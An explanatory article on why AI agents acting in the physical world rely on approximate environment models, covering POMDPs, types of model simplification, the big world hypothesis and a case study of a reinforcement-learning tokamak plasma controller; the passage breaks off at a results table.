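# Why AI agents acting in the real world rely on approximate models of their environment

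## What a model of the environment is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or its observations come from. Chess programs, warehouse robots and fusion reactor controllers are all agents. To choose well, an agent needs some way to anticipate what its actions will lead to. It usually does this with a model, which is a mathematical representation of the environment that predicts some consequences of actions. The rules of chess specify exactly how each move changes the board. Agents that act in the physical world, however, use approximate models, which omit or misstate part of how the environment behaves, because limits on measurement and computation make an exact model impossible.

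### The loop of observation and action

For example, a robot might deliver parcels from the mailroom of an office building to a desk at the far end of the same floor. Counters on its wheels record how far each wheel has turned, and ultrasound sensors measure the distance to the nearest obstacle. Several times a second, the robot reads its sensors, chooses a movement and makes it.

Neither half of this loop is reliable. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) starts from a similar robot. When it tries to move, it sometimes stays where it is or goes too far, and its sensors sometimes report a T-junction as an L-junction. The paper's framework for such problems, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is still the field's standard way of describing them.

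A POMDP distinguishes between state and observation. The state is a description of the environment complete enough to fix the probabilities of what happens next, given an action. For the delivery robot, it would include position and heading, battery charge, whether the parcel is aboard, which doors are open, and where people are walking. Once the state and action are known, how the robot got there doesn't change those probabilities, which is what "Markov" in the name refers to. An observation is what the sensors report, usually a noisy reading of part of the state. In a corridor, the robot gets a few distance readings, and a dozen other places on the floor might produce the same ones.

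In symbols, a POMDP is a list of six things, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

| Symbol | What it is | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| S | the set of states | every combination of position, battery charge, open doors and so on |
| A | the set of actions | forward, turn left, turn right, wait |
| T(s, a, s′) | the transition function: the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ | the chance that "forward" carries it into the next stretch of corridor |
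| R(s, a) | the reward: the number the agent can expect to receive at once for taking action a in state s | 10 for handing over the parcel, −5 for hitting someone |
| Ω | the set of observations | every possible set of sensor readings |
| O(s′, a, o) | the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′ | the chance that a closed door returns an echo from 80 cm |

A policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action. To compare policies one needs to count rewards that come later, and the usual way is to shrink them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the 10 points for a delivery three steps from now count for 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward to expect from that state, with this discounting. For a policy π that picks its action directly from the state, value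 obeys an equation that refers back to itself:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words, the value of being here is the reward for the next action plus the discounted value of wherever that action may lead, each destination weighted by its probability.

The robot cannot observe its state directly, but it can keep a belief state, a probability for every state it might be in, and update it after each step. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a row of four squares, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Square 3 is the goal and the only one that looks different from the others. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into the end wall leaves the agent in place. The agent starts with equal belief, one third each, in squares 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal.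 The transition function spreads the old belief over the squares the move could have led to, which puts one third on the goal. The observation rules out the goal, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.10 for square 1 and 0.45 each for squares 2 and 4. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability of square 4 is 0.736, so the agent has a good idea of where it is even though squares 1, 2 and 4 look the same.

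Every step of that calculation used T and O. Kaelbling and colleagues take both as given, because they address planning with "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics". A real delivery robot does not have such a model. T is the building's true transition function, but the robot's computer holds a separate one, M(s, a, s′), which an engineer wrote down or a program estimated from data. The robot uses M in place of T to work out the value of going left or right, so any difference between the two affects the calculation behind its choice of corridor.

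### Three uses of a model

M is a model of the environment in the sense used here. Many researchers now use the term "world model" instead, often in a broader sense. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses it for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu also classifies the ways an agent can use a world model, and the delivery robot could use one in any of these ways.

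The robot could plan at the moment of acting. Before each movement, it would run several possible sequences of actions through M, add up the reward M predicts for each, and choose the best. In model predictive control, the robot carries out only the first action of the chosen sequence, then reads its sensors and plans again. A mistake in M then does harm for only a short time before new readings come in.

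The robot could also practise beforehand in a simulator, which is a model run as a program. There it can cross the building a million times, crash without breaking anything, and start again from the same spot. The standard method is reinforcement learning, which finds a policy by trial and error, guided by the numerical reward. On the day of the delivery, the robot follows the policy and may not use M at all. But the policy can already contain M's mistakes. If the simulator's floor has more grip than the real one, for example, the robot will have practised taking corners too fast.

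The remaining possibility is that the model is implicit in the policy, with no separate component M. Suppose that engineers train the robot only to copy the steering of human operators. Its program never computes a next position, yet the robot brakes ahead of blind corners. It probably couldn't do that well unless something in the policy reflected what tends to come round them. Zhu claims only that effective decisions "often" require a policy to capture relevant parts of the environment implicitly, so whether a given policy does so has to be tested by experiment.

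Agents also vary in how much they rely on their models. *Agents Modeling the World*, a section of a textbook on computational agents, describes two extremes. At one extreme, the model is so good that the agent can ignore its sensors and track its position by calculation alone, which navigators call dead reckoning. At the other, a purely reactive system maps each sensor reading to an action and keeps no record of anything. The belief update above lies in between because it uses the model to make a prediction and sensor readings to correct it.

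### Three kinds of approximation

An approximate model can depart from its environment in several ways. Three of them are easy to see on the delivery robot.

The first way to simplify a model is to leave a feature out. The robot's map doesn't record the colour of the walls. This does no harm, because colour doesn't affect where the wheels take the robot and ultrasound can't detect it. The omission would matter if the robot had a camera and worked in a building where each wing had its own colour, because it could then use wall colour to tell which wing it was in.

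People are a more serious omission. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes a method robots use to estimate their own position. Two museum tour-guide robots, Rhino in Bonn and Minerva in Washington, ran on it. The standard version of the method assumes a static world, in which the robot's location is the only thing that systematically affects its sensor readings. That assumption is false in a museum, where visitors crowd round the robot and block its sensors for long periods, and earlier systems that relied on it typically failed in such places. Fox and colleagues left the visitors out of the model and added a filter, which updates the robot's belief about its position using only the readings that objects on the map are likely to have produced. The filter discards most of the readings caused by visitors.

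A second kind of approximation merges states. The delivery robot's model records only which 10 cm square of floor the robot is in, instead of its exact position. Rhino and Minerva used a grid like this, with squares usually between 10 and 40 cm wide and headings in steps of 2 or 5 degrees. For a hall 30 metres on a side, the model distinguishes 16.2 million combinations of square and heading at the finest of those settings and 405,000 at the coarsest.

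Merging has a subtler effect than blurring the map. Suppose the robot moves exactly 6 cm east, every time, without fail. If it could be anywhere in its square, the move takes it into the next square with probability 0.6, because only a start in the last 6 of the 10 cm gets it across the line. A perfectly regular motion has become a gamble. Now suppose the first move left the robot in the same square. It must then be in the last 4 cm, so a second move is certain to take it out, but the merged model, which records only the square, still gives 0.6. History has started to matter, which is just what a proper state should prevent. (Leaving out wall colour is also a merger, strictly speaking, of states that differ only in colour. It does no damage because those states really do behave alike.)

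The third kind simplifies a law. The robot's model calculates distance by multiplying wheel rotations by the circumference of the wheel, as if wheels never slipped, but they do slip on a polished floor. If the wheels lose 2% of their travel to slip, then after 50 metres of corridor the calculated position is a metre ahead of the real one, which is enough for the robot to mistake one door for its neighbour. *Agents Modeling the World* lists slipping wheels, wheels of slightly the wrong diameter, and motors that take time to get up to speed as examples of noise in dead reckoning. The errors accumulate until the position estimate is useless. Fox and colleagues allow for such errors without predicting when a wheel will slip. Their motion model gives a spread of possible end points for each movement, so the robot's belief about its position widens as it drives and narrows again when the sensors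 detect something on the map.

### Accuracy and usefulness

*World model*, an introductory page on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what agents are), suggests that any workable definition of a model will include a parameter for how wrong the model is, since an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of its world. The page adds that this parameter may have to be a partial ordering rather than a single number, meaning that some pairs of models have no ranking, because models can be wrong in ways that are not comparable. For example, a map with one wall in the wrong place and a map that ignores slip cannot be ranked against each other.

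A model can predict more accurately and still lead an agent to act less effectively. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports an example from cart-pole, a simulated control task in which the agent keeps a pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. With a trained model, the agent earned a reward of 176, close to an expert's score. A search then adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to make the agent do worse, with a heavy penalty for any loss of accuracy. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score, which measures how much probability the model assigns to what actually happens one step later, improved slightly. The agent's plans under the two models looked much alike except for a spike at a single moment.

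This sabotage shows only that a model can be bad despite a good accuracy score, not that ordinary training will produce such a model. In the same work, Lambert and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to ordinary practice, comparing accuracy and reward across 1,000 models of cart-pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but the trend broke down when the data covered more of the possible states. So accuracy seems to track usefulness to some extent, if it is measured in the situations the task leads to. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that research has often found no correlation between a model's predictive accuracy and the quality of the actions chosen with it.

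A more accurate model can serve an agent worse. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states in which an accurate model is wrong. For example, a model of the office floor might be right to the centimetre everywhere, except that it records one locked glass door as open space. The gap looks like a shortcut, so the planner sends the robot there on every trip. With a map that was 20 cm off everywhere but marked the door, the robot would deliver the parcel. The paper also notes that a poor model can serve an agent well if the agent acts in ways that never expose the model's errors.

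The same gap appears in newer models that generate video of what a robot would see next. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, separates tests of whether predicted futures are plausible from tests of whether they help an agent that acts on them repeatedly. With repeated use, small errors can accumulate until control breaks down. *World-in-World* (2025) ran the second kind of test in four environments and found that visual quality alone did not guarantee success at the task. Controllability (roughly, how closely the predicted scene follows the action) mattered more.

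One could therefore judge a model only by whether it supports the right decisions, not by its accuracy. Value equivalence makes this idea precise by requiring the model to give the same results as the environment in value calculations for a chosen set of policies and value functions. *Agents Modeling the World* takes a similar view without the mathematics, arguing that there is usually no "best model" independent of what the agent will do with it. For example, the delivery robot's map has 10 cm squares and no wall colours, so it would be nearly useless to a robot sent to repaint the corridor.

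## Why an exact model is out of reach

The engineers who drew the delivery robot's map chose what to leave out, but they had to leave something out. Four obstacles prevent an exact model: the environment has too many states to list, sensors have limited precision, predicting what will happen takes time, and the robot and its model are themselves part of the building. Some of these obstacles limit the model more than others, and in some environments a good choice of model avoids one or two of them.

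### The number of states

Suppose thirty yes-or-no features describe the office floor: whether each of twenty doors is open, whether the lift works, whether the parcel is aboard, and so on. Each added feature doubles the number of states, so thirty features give 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. The transition function must include a probability for every pair of current and next states. For a single action such as "forward", that makes 2⁶⁰ entries, roughly 10¹⁸. At one byte each, they would fill more than a million one-terabyte drives.

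Filling in the table would be harder than storing it. A robot that took ten steps a second and never visited the same state twice would need 3.4 years to try "forward" once in every state, and one trial gives very little information about a probability.

Nobody builds such a table, because most features depend directly on only a few others. Whether door 7 will be open a moment from now may depend only on whether it is open now, whether someone is standing at it, and whether the fire alarm is ringing. Three yes-or-no features have eight combinations, so door 7 requires eight probabilities. If each of the 30 features depends on just three, describing the whole floor for one action takes 30 × 8 = 240 probabilities.

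The drop from 10¹⁸ numbers to 240 comes entirely from assuming that each feature depends only on its three, and that the features change independently of one another once the present state is fixed. The 240 numbers are exact only if both assumptions hold. Suppose the engineers forget to include the fire alarm and record only that each open door has a 1% chance of closing in any given minute. In the model, the chance that all twenty close in the same minute is then 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, but in the real building a fire drill closes them all together twice a year.

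There is some reason to expect short cuts like this, since things mostly affect what is next to them. But a local rule helps less with predicting far ahead. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. A table of 2⁹ = 512 entries therefore gives the exact rule for a grid of any size. To predict one cell two ticks ahead, however, an agent needs to know the current colours of 25 cells, and for ten ticks ahead, 441, so the amount it must observe grows with the length of the forecast even though the rule is tiny. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses Life as its example of an environment with local rules and makes the same point about longer forecasts.

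### The precision of sensors

Even a short, exact rule is of limited use to an agent that cannot measure its starting point exactly. Imagine a dial whose pointer doubles its angle every second, with no randomness, so that 10° becomes 20°, then 40°, and wraps round when it passes 360°. If a robot reads the starting angle as 10.1° when it is really 10°, its forecast is wrong by 0.2° after one second, 0.4° after two, and 102.4° after ten, which makes it useless. A sensor 1,000 times more accurate, with an error of 0.0001°, delays this failure only until about the twentieth second.

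In general, if errors double every τ seconds and a forecast remains useful until its error reaches E, then a starting error of e gives a horizon of

τ × log₂(E / e)

Dividing e by 1,000 adds log₂ 1,000 doublings to the horizon, which is just under ten. Dividing it by a million adds about twenty.

In many environments, errors grow more slowly than they do with the dial, or even shrink. The robot's error from wheel slip grows in proportion to distance, so if its wheels slipped a thousandth as much, it could travel a thousand times as far before mistaking one door for the next. In a room with a thermostat, errors shrink, and a wrong reading of this morning's temperature makes no difference by the evening. Errors that keep doubling, as the dial's do, are typical of chaotic systems such as the weather. Even in these systems, an agent that can take new readings doesn't need to forecast far ahead.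 A robot that read the dial every second, even with the poorer sensor, would always predict its position one second ahead to within 0.2°. Limited precision therefore prevents long forecasts in chaotic environments without ruling out good control.

### Working out the consequences

Chess has neither of these obstacles. The rules are short and exact, and both players can see the whole board. But with about thirty legal moves in a typical position, the next ten moves by each side can go 30²⁰ ways, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹. A computer that checked a billion of these a second would take about 11 trillion years. Chess programs therefore follow only the promising lines and estimate how good the position is at the end of each, so their values are approximate even though their transition function is exact.

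*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems that face an agent inside its own environment, uses the term logical uncertainty for not knowing what follows from one's own beliefs. The standard theory of rational belief rules this out by assuming that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Logical uncertainty also makes learning harder. An agent chooses between candidate models by comparing the probabilities they gave to what it has since observed. If it hasn't worked out what a model predicts, it can't tell whether an observation counts for or against that model.

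More computing power lets a chess program look further ahead, but there are some questions about exact rules that no general method can answer. The Game of Life can simulate any computer program, so asking whether a pattern will ever produce a certain shape includes asking whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer that question for every case. An agent can always run the rules forward one step at a time, but in general no method is much faster, and a forecast doesn't help if it takes as long as the event itself.

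### An agent inside its environment

Demski and Garrabrant explain the remaining obstacle by comparing two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and is smart enough to hold all of it in his head. Emmy lives in the world she acts on, so she is smaller than it and made of the same kind of parts. She can't hold a fully detailed model of her world in her head, because it would have to include her, her model, and the model's model of itself.

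A delivery robot cannot hold an exact model of the building it works in, because the building includes the robot's own memory. A memory of n bits can hold 2ⁿ different contents. The building also has at least one door that can be open or shut whatever the memory holds, so the building has at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible states. At least two of those states must therefore correspond to the same memory contents. Adding memory doesn't help, because it also increases the number of states the building can be in.

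This argument rules out a separate record for every state, but not a compact description. A program a few lines long can print its own text in full, and a table of 512 entries describes how a Life grid of any size changes. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be able to infer the consequences only very approximately. So if the world has a short description, the difficulty is again one of computation. It is severe, because a complete simulation of the building would have to simulate the computer running it.

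More compression or computing power also can't remove the difficulty that arises when an environment reacts to predictions about it. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone trying to map the final route of a road under construction, when the builders will see the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate. The same problem arises in rock-paper-scissors when the players can predict each other. Game theory resolves it by having each player choose every move with probability one third. A forecast in probabilities can then be correct, but it no longer tells either player which move the other will make. A milder version could occur in the office. If the robot displayed its planned route, people might see it and step out of the way, making the robot's forecast of a crowded corridor wrong.

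Much of learning theory assumes that the true environment is among the candidate models an agent starts with, but an agent like Emmy can't count on that. Even so, if she starts with equal trust in 1,000 models and updates it by Bayes' rule, her predictions will never score more than about ten bits worse in total than those of the best model, where each prediction's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. This guarantee covers only prediction. Demski and Garrabrant list what can still go wrong when every candidate is false: trust can swing between models forever, stated probabilities can fail to match actual frequencies, and the agent can misidentify what causes what, which is especially serious if it has to choose actions.

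### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, reinforcement learning researchers Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the big world hypothesis. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment", as quoted in Jeen's *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent cannot perceive the full state of the environment or represent the best action for every state, so it has to decide well with limited understanding. Javed had presented the idea in a talk at the University of Alberta in March 2023, according to the Alberta research institute Amii (2023).

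Javed and Sutton argue, in Jeen's account, that more powerful computers won't put an exact model within reach because the world grows more complex along with them. Better hardware brings finer sensors, which produce data that is harder to simulate. It also leads to more capable agents, which are also harder to simulate. A model of a Go game against a beginner can treat the beginner's moves as nearly random, but a model of a game against AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has to reproduce AlphaZero's complicated policy.

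The argument from other agents seems stronger, because a more capable opponent changes what an agent has to predict to win. With a sharper camera, the delivery robot still doesn't have to predict every pixel, since it can ignore any detail its task doesn't need.

If the hypothesis is right, an agent will often do better by continually adjusting an approximate solution to the part of the world it is currently in than by learning one solution and stopping. Researchers call this tracking. For example, a robot that can store only one detailed floor plan should relearn the plan whenever it changes floors.

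Earlier work usually tested this idea by capping an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such caps ad hoc. In the formal version they presented in December 2025, the agent is limited because it is inside its environment. That environment can simulate any algorithm and follows the same local rule everywhere. They cite Conway's Game of Life, which has both properties, to show that such environments exist, but they do not propose building an agent in it.

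The agent in this setting is an automaton, a machine that reads an input, produces an output and updates an internal state by fixed rules. In Life, it would be a finite patch of cells, some for input, some for output and the rest for memory, all updated by the grid's ordinary rule. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the grid can affect the memory only through the input cells, the patch faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. Its behaviour is then equivalent to a policy with memory. The division between agent and environment, which standard theory assumes, here follows from the rules of a single world.

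They also prove that the agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its internal state space, which is finite, so it cannot produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. For example, a patch with three memory cells has eight internal states. As long as its input stays the same, it must return to an earlier internal state within eight ticks and then repeat itself, so it can't give a signal on every ninth tick. A bigger patch can produce longer cycles, but some cycles will always be too long for it. The result is modest, because every finite machine has such a limit and the proof doesn't show that the limit rules out any useful task.

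Their claim about learning depends on a measure they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given sequence:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour)

An agent that always does the same thing scores low because its future is simple to begin with. An agent that acts at random also scores low, because its past doesn't help predict its future. An agent scores high only if its behaviour is complex but predictable from its past.

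No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction errors instead. They compare two copies of the agent's predictor, one frozen at the present moment and one that keeps learning. The agent's score is how much larger the frozen copy's squared errors are. The agent scores well by seeking experience that it can't predict yet but can learn to predict. If it stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero.

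An agent that stops learning does worse largely because of the measure Lewandowski and colleagues chose. A robot that had stopped learning but delivered every parcel on an unchanging floor would also score zero. They speculate that the measure is linked to ordinary tasks, in that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour at or below that level.

Sustaining the score was hard in practice. In the experiment, the agent observed only its own actions, so it had full control over its experience. Deep networks with the usual nonlinear units failed to sustain their interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained it by producing a wave that kept changing shape, and they did much better with more layers.

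### Memory and complexity

*Learning in a Small/Big World* (Leung, 2026) works out, for a simple problem in economics, how fast memory has to grow to keep up with a more complex world. A decision maker wants to know which of N possible states of the world is the true one. The true state never changes, and in each period the decision maker makes a guess and then receives a noisy signal. Someone with unlimited memory would eventually be certain of the answer, but Leung's decision maker has only M memory states and moves between them by a fixed rule. The world is "small" if N is small relative to M, and "big" otherwise.

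With complexity N fixed, the loss compared with a perfect reasoner shrinks exponentially as memory M grows. Leung then lets both grow together, assuming that no signal becomes decisive and that nearly all the states remain distinguishable. A wrong guess counts as a loss of 1. If memory grows sufficiently faster than complexity (N grows like M to some power below 1), the loss vanishes. If complexity grows at least as fast as memory, as when both double together, any limit that the loss approaches equals 1 minus the largest share of prior probability that lies on a set of states negligible in number compared with M. For example, if one state starts with probability ½ and the others share the rest equally, the limit is ½. If all states start out equally likely, the limit is 1, and the decision maker learns essentially nothing.

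A computer can meet this condition more easily than it may seem, because Leung counts distinct memory states, and every extra bit doubles their number. Thirty yes-or-no features make 2³⁰ possible worlds, while a 60-bit memory has 2⁶⁰ states, the square of that number. But Leung assumes that the decision maker knows from the start how likely each signal is in each possible world, and can choose the best updating rule in advance without any effort. A robot would have to store or learn those likelihoods, which brings back the problem of the enormous table.

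Leung's main finding is that in a big world it can be best to ignore some possibilities. For example, suppose an agent has three memory states and must guess which of three equally likely states of the world is true. Each signal it receives is twice as likely in the state it points to as in either of the others. If the agent guesses the state the last signal pointed to, it is right 50% of the time. It can instead ignore state 3 and use the spare memory state to represent uncertainty between states 1 and 2. It is then always wrong when state 3 is true, but its accuracy in the other two states can get arbitrarily close to 80%, so its average approaches 53.3%. The two rules tie at 60% when signals are three times as likely in the right state, and with clearer signals it is better to consider all three states. Leung shows that the states worth ignoring are those that are unlikely, unimportant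 to get right, or hard to tell apart from others. Engineers use much the same criteria to decide what to leave off a robot's map.

### Do larger models converge on reality?

Some researchers expect the world to become easier to model as networks grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Under the hypothesis, pictures and sentences are both shadows of the same world.

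Jeen summarises three reasons for this idea and contrasts it with the big world hypothesis. The more tasks a network has to perform, the fewer internal representations will work for all of them. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. And deep networks tend to find simple explanations of their data, which further narrows the range of representations.

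The evidence comes from comparing which items different networks treat as similar. A network converts each picture or caption into a list of numbers and places similar items close together. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each captioned picture, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and the caption's ten nearest in a language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. They reported that the overlap was larger for more capable language models.

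Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with many more items to choose from. The average overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Two models can share a neighbour in a small collection because nothing closer is available. When the collection is large, a vision model may match a photograph of a car to other cars in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to captions about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind, vision with vision or language with language, kept their agreement as the collection grew, so the drop is not just a result of selecting ten items out of millions. The paper, *Back into Plato's Cave*, concludes that image and text models share broad categories but not finer structure. It also reports that the gain from stronger language models levels off with recent ones.

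Other critics doubt that agreement between networks would show accuracy, even if it were real. Gröger and colleagues tested the measures of agreement in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). According to Koepke and colleagues, correcting for network size removed most of the evidence for overall convergence and left only the similarity between near neighbours. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis may mistake spurious correlation for genuine representation. For instance, if the trolleys in every training photograph stood next to a lift, two networks could agree perfectly while both treated lifts as a sign of trolleys. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data, but argues that Huh and colleagues never make clear what the representations are supposed to converge to.

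Even if the hypothesis is true, it would mainly ease the problem of size, because the world would be regular enough for a large network to capture in far fewer numbers than a full table needs. The limits of sensing, computation and self-inclusion would remain. Networks that all learned the rule that drives the dial still couldn't predict the pointer's angle a minute ahead from a reading of 10.1°. Having the same rules of chess doesn't shorten the search for a move, and the computer that holds the shared model is still part of the world it describes. A robot would still have to check whether the glass door on this floor is locked this morning, because even a perfect statistical model of office buildings wouldn't include that. For this reason, Jeen seems hasty in suggesting that, if the hypothesis holds, agents trained in simulators built on such models should work in the real world without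 further practice.

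## A fusion plasma controller trained on simplified physics

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnetic fields to hold a very hot gas away from its walls. The gas is a plasma, which means its electrons have come loose from its nuclei, so it conducts electricity and responds to magnets. Physicists hope to generate power by fusing the nuclei. The Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne uses a tokamak called TCV (Tokamak à Configuration Variable) to study how the plasma's shape affects its behaviour. The vessel is 1.5 metres high, and 19 coils control the plasma's position, shape and current.

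Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a single neural network to set all 19 coils. Ten thousand times a second, it reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and chooses a voltage for each coil. None of the measurements gives the plasma's outline directly, so the network, like the delivery robot, can't observe the full state directly. It also has to react quickly, because tall, narrow plasmas hold their heat better, but once one drifts up or down, the drift grows exponentially. In the most unstable TCV experiment, an uncorrected drift would have doubled about every half millisecond, or once every five actions.

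The conventional approach splits this job among several controllers, and engineers have to redesign much of the system for each new shape. The team instead trained the neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulator and ran it on TCV without further training. Errors in the simulator could therefore have carried over into its policy.

### The simulator and its omissions

The simulator, a program called FGE, combines three sets of equations. Circuit equations describe the coils and the metal walls of the vessel. For conductor i, they state that

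V_i = R_i I_i + d/dt Σ M_ij I_j

where V is the voltage from the power supply (zero for the walls), R is resistance and I is current. M_ij measures how strongly a changing current in conductor j induces a voltage in conductor i. The sum runs over every conductor j, including the plasma.

The Grad–Shafranov equation determines the plasma's shape. It assumes that the magnetic force on the plasma's current exactly balances the outward push of its pressure, or J × B = ∇p. If the plasma is the same all the way round the ring, this becomes one equation for the magnetic flux ψ on a vertical slice through the ring:

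r ∂/∂r (1/r · ∂ψ/∂r) + ∂²ψ/∂z² = −μ₀r² dp/dψ − F dF/dψ

Here r is the distance from the machine's central axis, z is height, p is pressure, μ₀ is a physical constant, and F is r times the magnetic field that runs around the ring. The outermost closed contour of ψ is the edge of the plasma.

The equation doesn't determine how p and F vary between the centre and the edge. In a real plasma, that depends on how heat and current spread through the gas and on any external heating. FGE leaves these processes out and instead uses simple polynomial curves, which depend on the total current and two adjustable numbers: β_p, the ratio of the plasma's pressure to magnetic pressure, and q_A, which controls how strongly the current concentrates at the centre.

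The remaining equation describes how the total current changes over time. It is a lumped equation, which treats the whole plasma as a single loop of wire with one resistance, R_p, and one inductance, L_p. FGE therefore makes the same three kinds of approximation as the delivery robot's model. It leaves out heating, merges all plasmas that share the same few numbers, and simplifies the law for current.

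A more complete simulator was possible, and Degrave and colleagues suggest using one in future work. But reinforcement learning needs many trials, and even the simplified equations are slow to solve. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* that during training FGE took about two seconds to simulate a tenth of a millisecond, so simulating one second of plasma took more than five hours. The agent's random exploration slowed the solver by producing odd plasma states. Degrave and colleagues ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training still generally took one to three days.

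Tracey and colleagues gave up some accuracy to save more time. They let the solver stop at an error of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁸, which made training two to three times faster without significantly changing the simulated results. They also had some copies of the simulator start partway through the task, so the agent could practise the later stages from the beginning of training. Splitting the task into three stages this way cut the time to reach a score of 96 out of 100 from 40 hours to about 10. Their method for calculating the starting states ignored currents induced in the vessel walls, so the end of one stage didn't quite match the start of the next. This mismatch caused no noticeable problems on TCV, probably because the agent still practised the whole task in other copies.

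### Designing around the gaps

A drift can double in half a millisecond, so even a short delay matters. Degrave and colleagues used TCV data to estimate the delay and noise in its sensors and the delay and voltage offset in its power supplies, and added these to the simulator. They also added a second voltage offset, drawn at random for each simulated run. The real power supplies are more complicated, but this simple version captured what mattered for keeping the plasma stable.

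The missing plasma physics was harder to deal with, because β_p, q_A and R_p vary between experiments and the controller can't measure them directly. For each simulated run, Degrave and colleagues drew new values from ranges based on past experiments and kept them constant throughout. They hid these values from the agent, so it had to find a policy that worked across the whole range. Researchers call this method domain randomisation. The draws were log-uniform, which gives equal weight to equal ratios. For example, if R_p could lie anywhere between 1 and 4 units, half the draws would fall between 1 and 2.

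Domain randomisation makes up for a missing physical law by training the policy on a range of cases. FGE can't predict how much a heating beam will raise the pressure, but a policy trained at both low and high pressure may work at either. The policy probably loses some precision, since the best policy for a range of plasmas is unlikely to be the best one for any particular plasma.

The policy network also had to be small, because TCV's control computer had only 50 microseconds in each cycle to run it. The network has no memory and reads only the latest measurements, which aren't enough to determine the plasma's state. Degrave and colleagues compensated during training with an actor-critic method, in which the policy network (the actor) chooses actions and a second network (the critic) estimates their value so that the actor can learn to prefer better ones. Only the actor has to run on the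 machine, so the critic can be larger and slower. They gave the critic a memory and 718,337 parameters, compared with the actor's 266,280. A critic without memory and about the same size as the actor produced notably worse policies. Even with 3.4 million parameters, a critic without memory didn't match the original, so memory mattered more than size.

A policy with memory might also have corrected small, persistent errors, but according to both TCV papers, it could adapt too closely to the simulator's dynamics. Tracey and colleagues instead calculated the average error in plasma current so far and gave it to the memoryless network as an extra input. In simulation, this greatly reduced the persistent error in current but slightly increased the shape error.

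The agent's short planning horizon probably made FGE's omissions less harmful. Degrave and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a reward 10 milliseconds away counted for 37% of its full value and one 50 milliseconds away for less than 1%. The simulator therefore mainly had to predict the effects of a change in coil voltage over the next few hundredths of a second. Predicting the plasma's temperature at the end of a one-second run mattered less.

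Varying the parameters only helps where the equations are roughly right. Degrave and colleagues knew the equations were inaccurate in some regimes, where an agent might learn to exploit the errors, as the delivery robot's planner did with the missing glass door. They therefore ended a simulated run with a large penalty whenever the plasma entered one of these regimes. They used the same rule to enforce operating limits, such as the maximum current in a coil.

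Degrave and colleagues used a milder penalty for a fault in the power supplies. When the current in a coil reverses direction, the supply can get stuck at zero if the requested voltage is too low. The team reduced the reward for currents near zero instead of simulating this fault. The policy learned to request higher voltages during a reversal, which avoided the problem on the real machine. But such penalties also stop the agent from using any good solutions in the regions it has learned to avoid.

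### Results on TCV

In the main test, TCV's usual controller created the plasma and then handed control to the neural network. The network raised the current to 150 kiloamperes (kA), made the plasma taller, moved it 10 cm vertically and changed the shape of its edge. It then returned the plasma to its starting condition and reduced the current. The root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA in current and 0.75 cm in shape, below the limits of 5 kA and 2 cm that Degrave and colleagues considered acceptable.

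They also trained separate policies for four more difficult plasmas:

| Experiment | Error in current (kA) | Error in shape (cm) |
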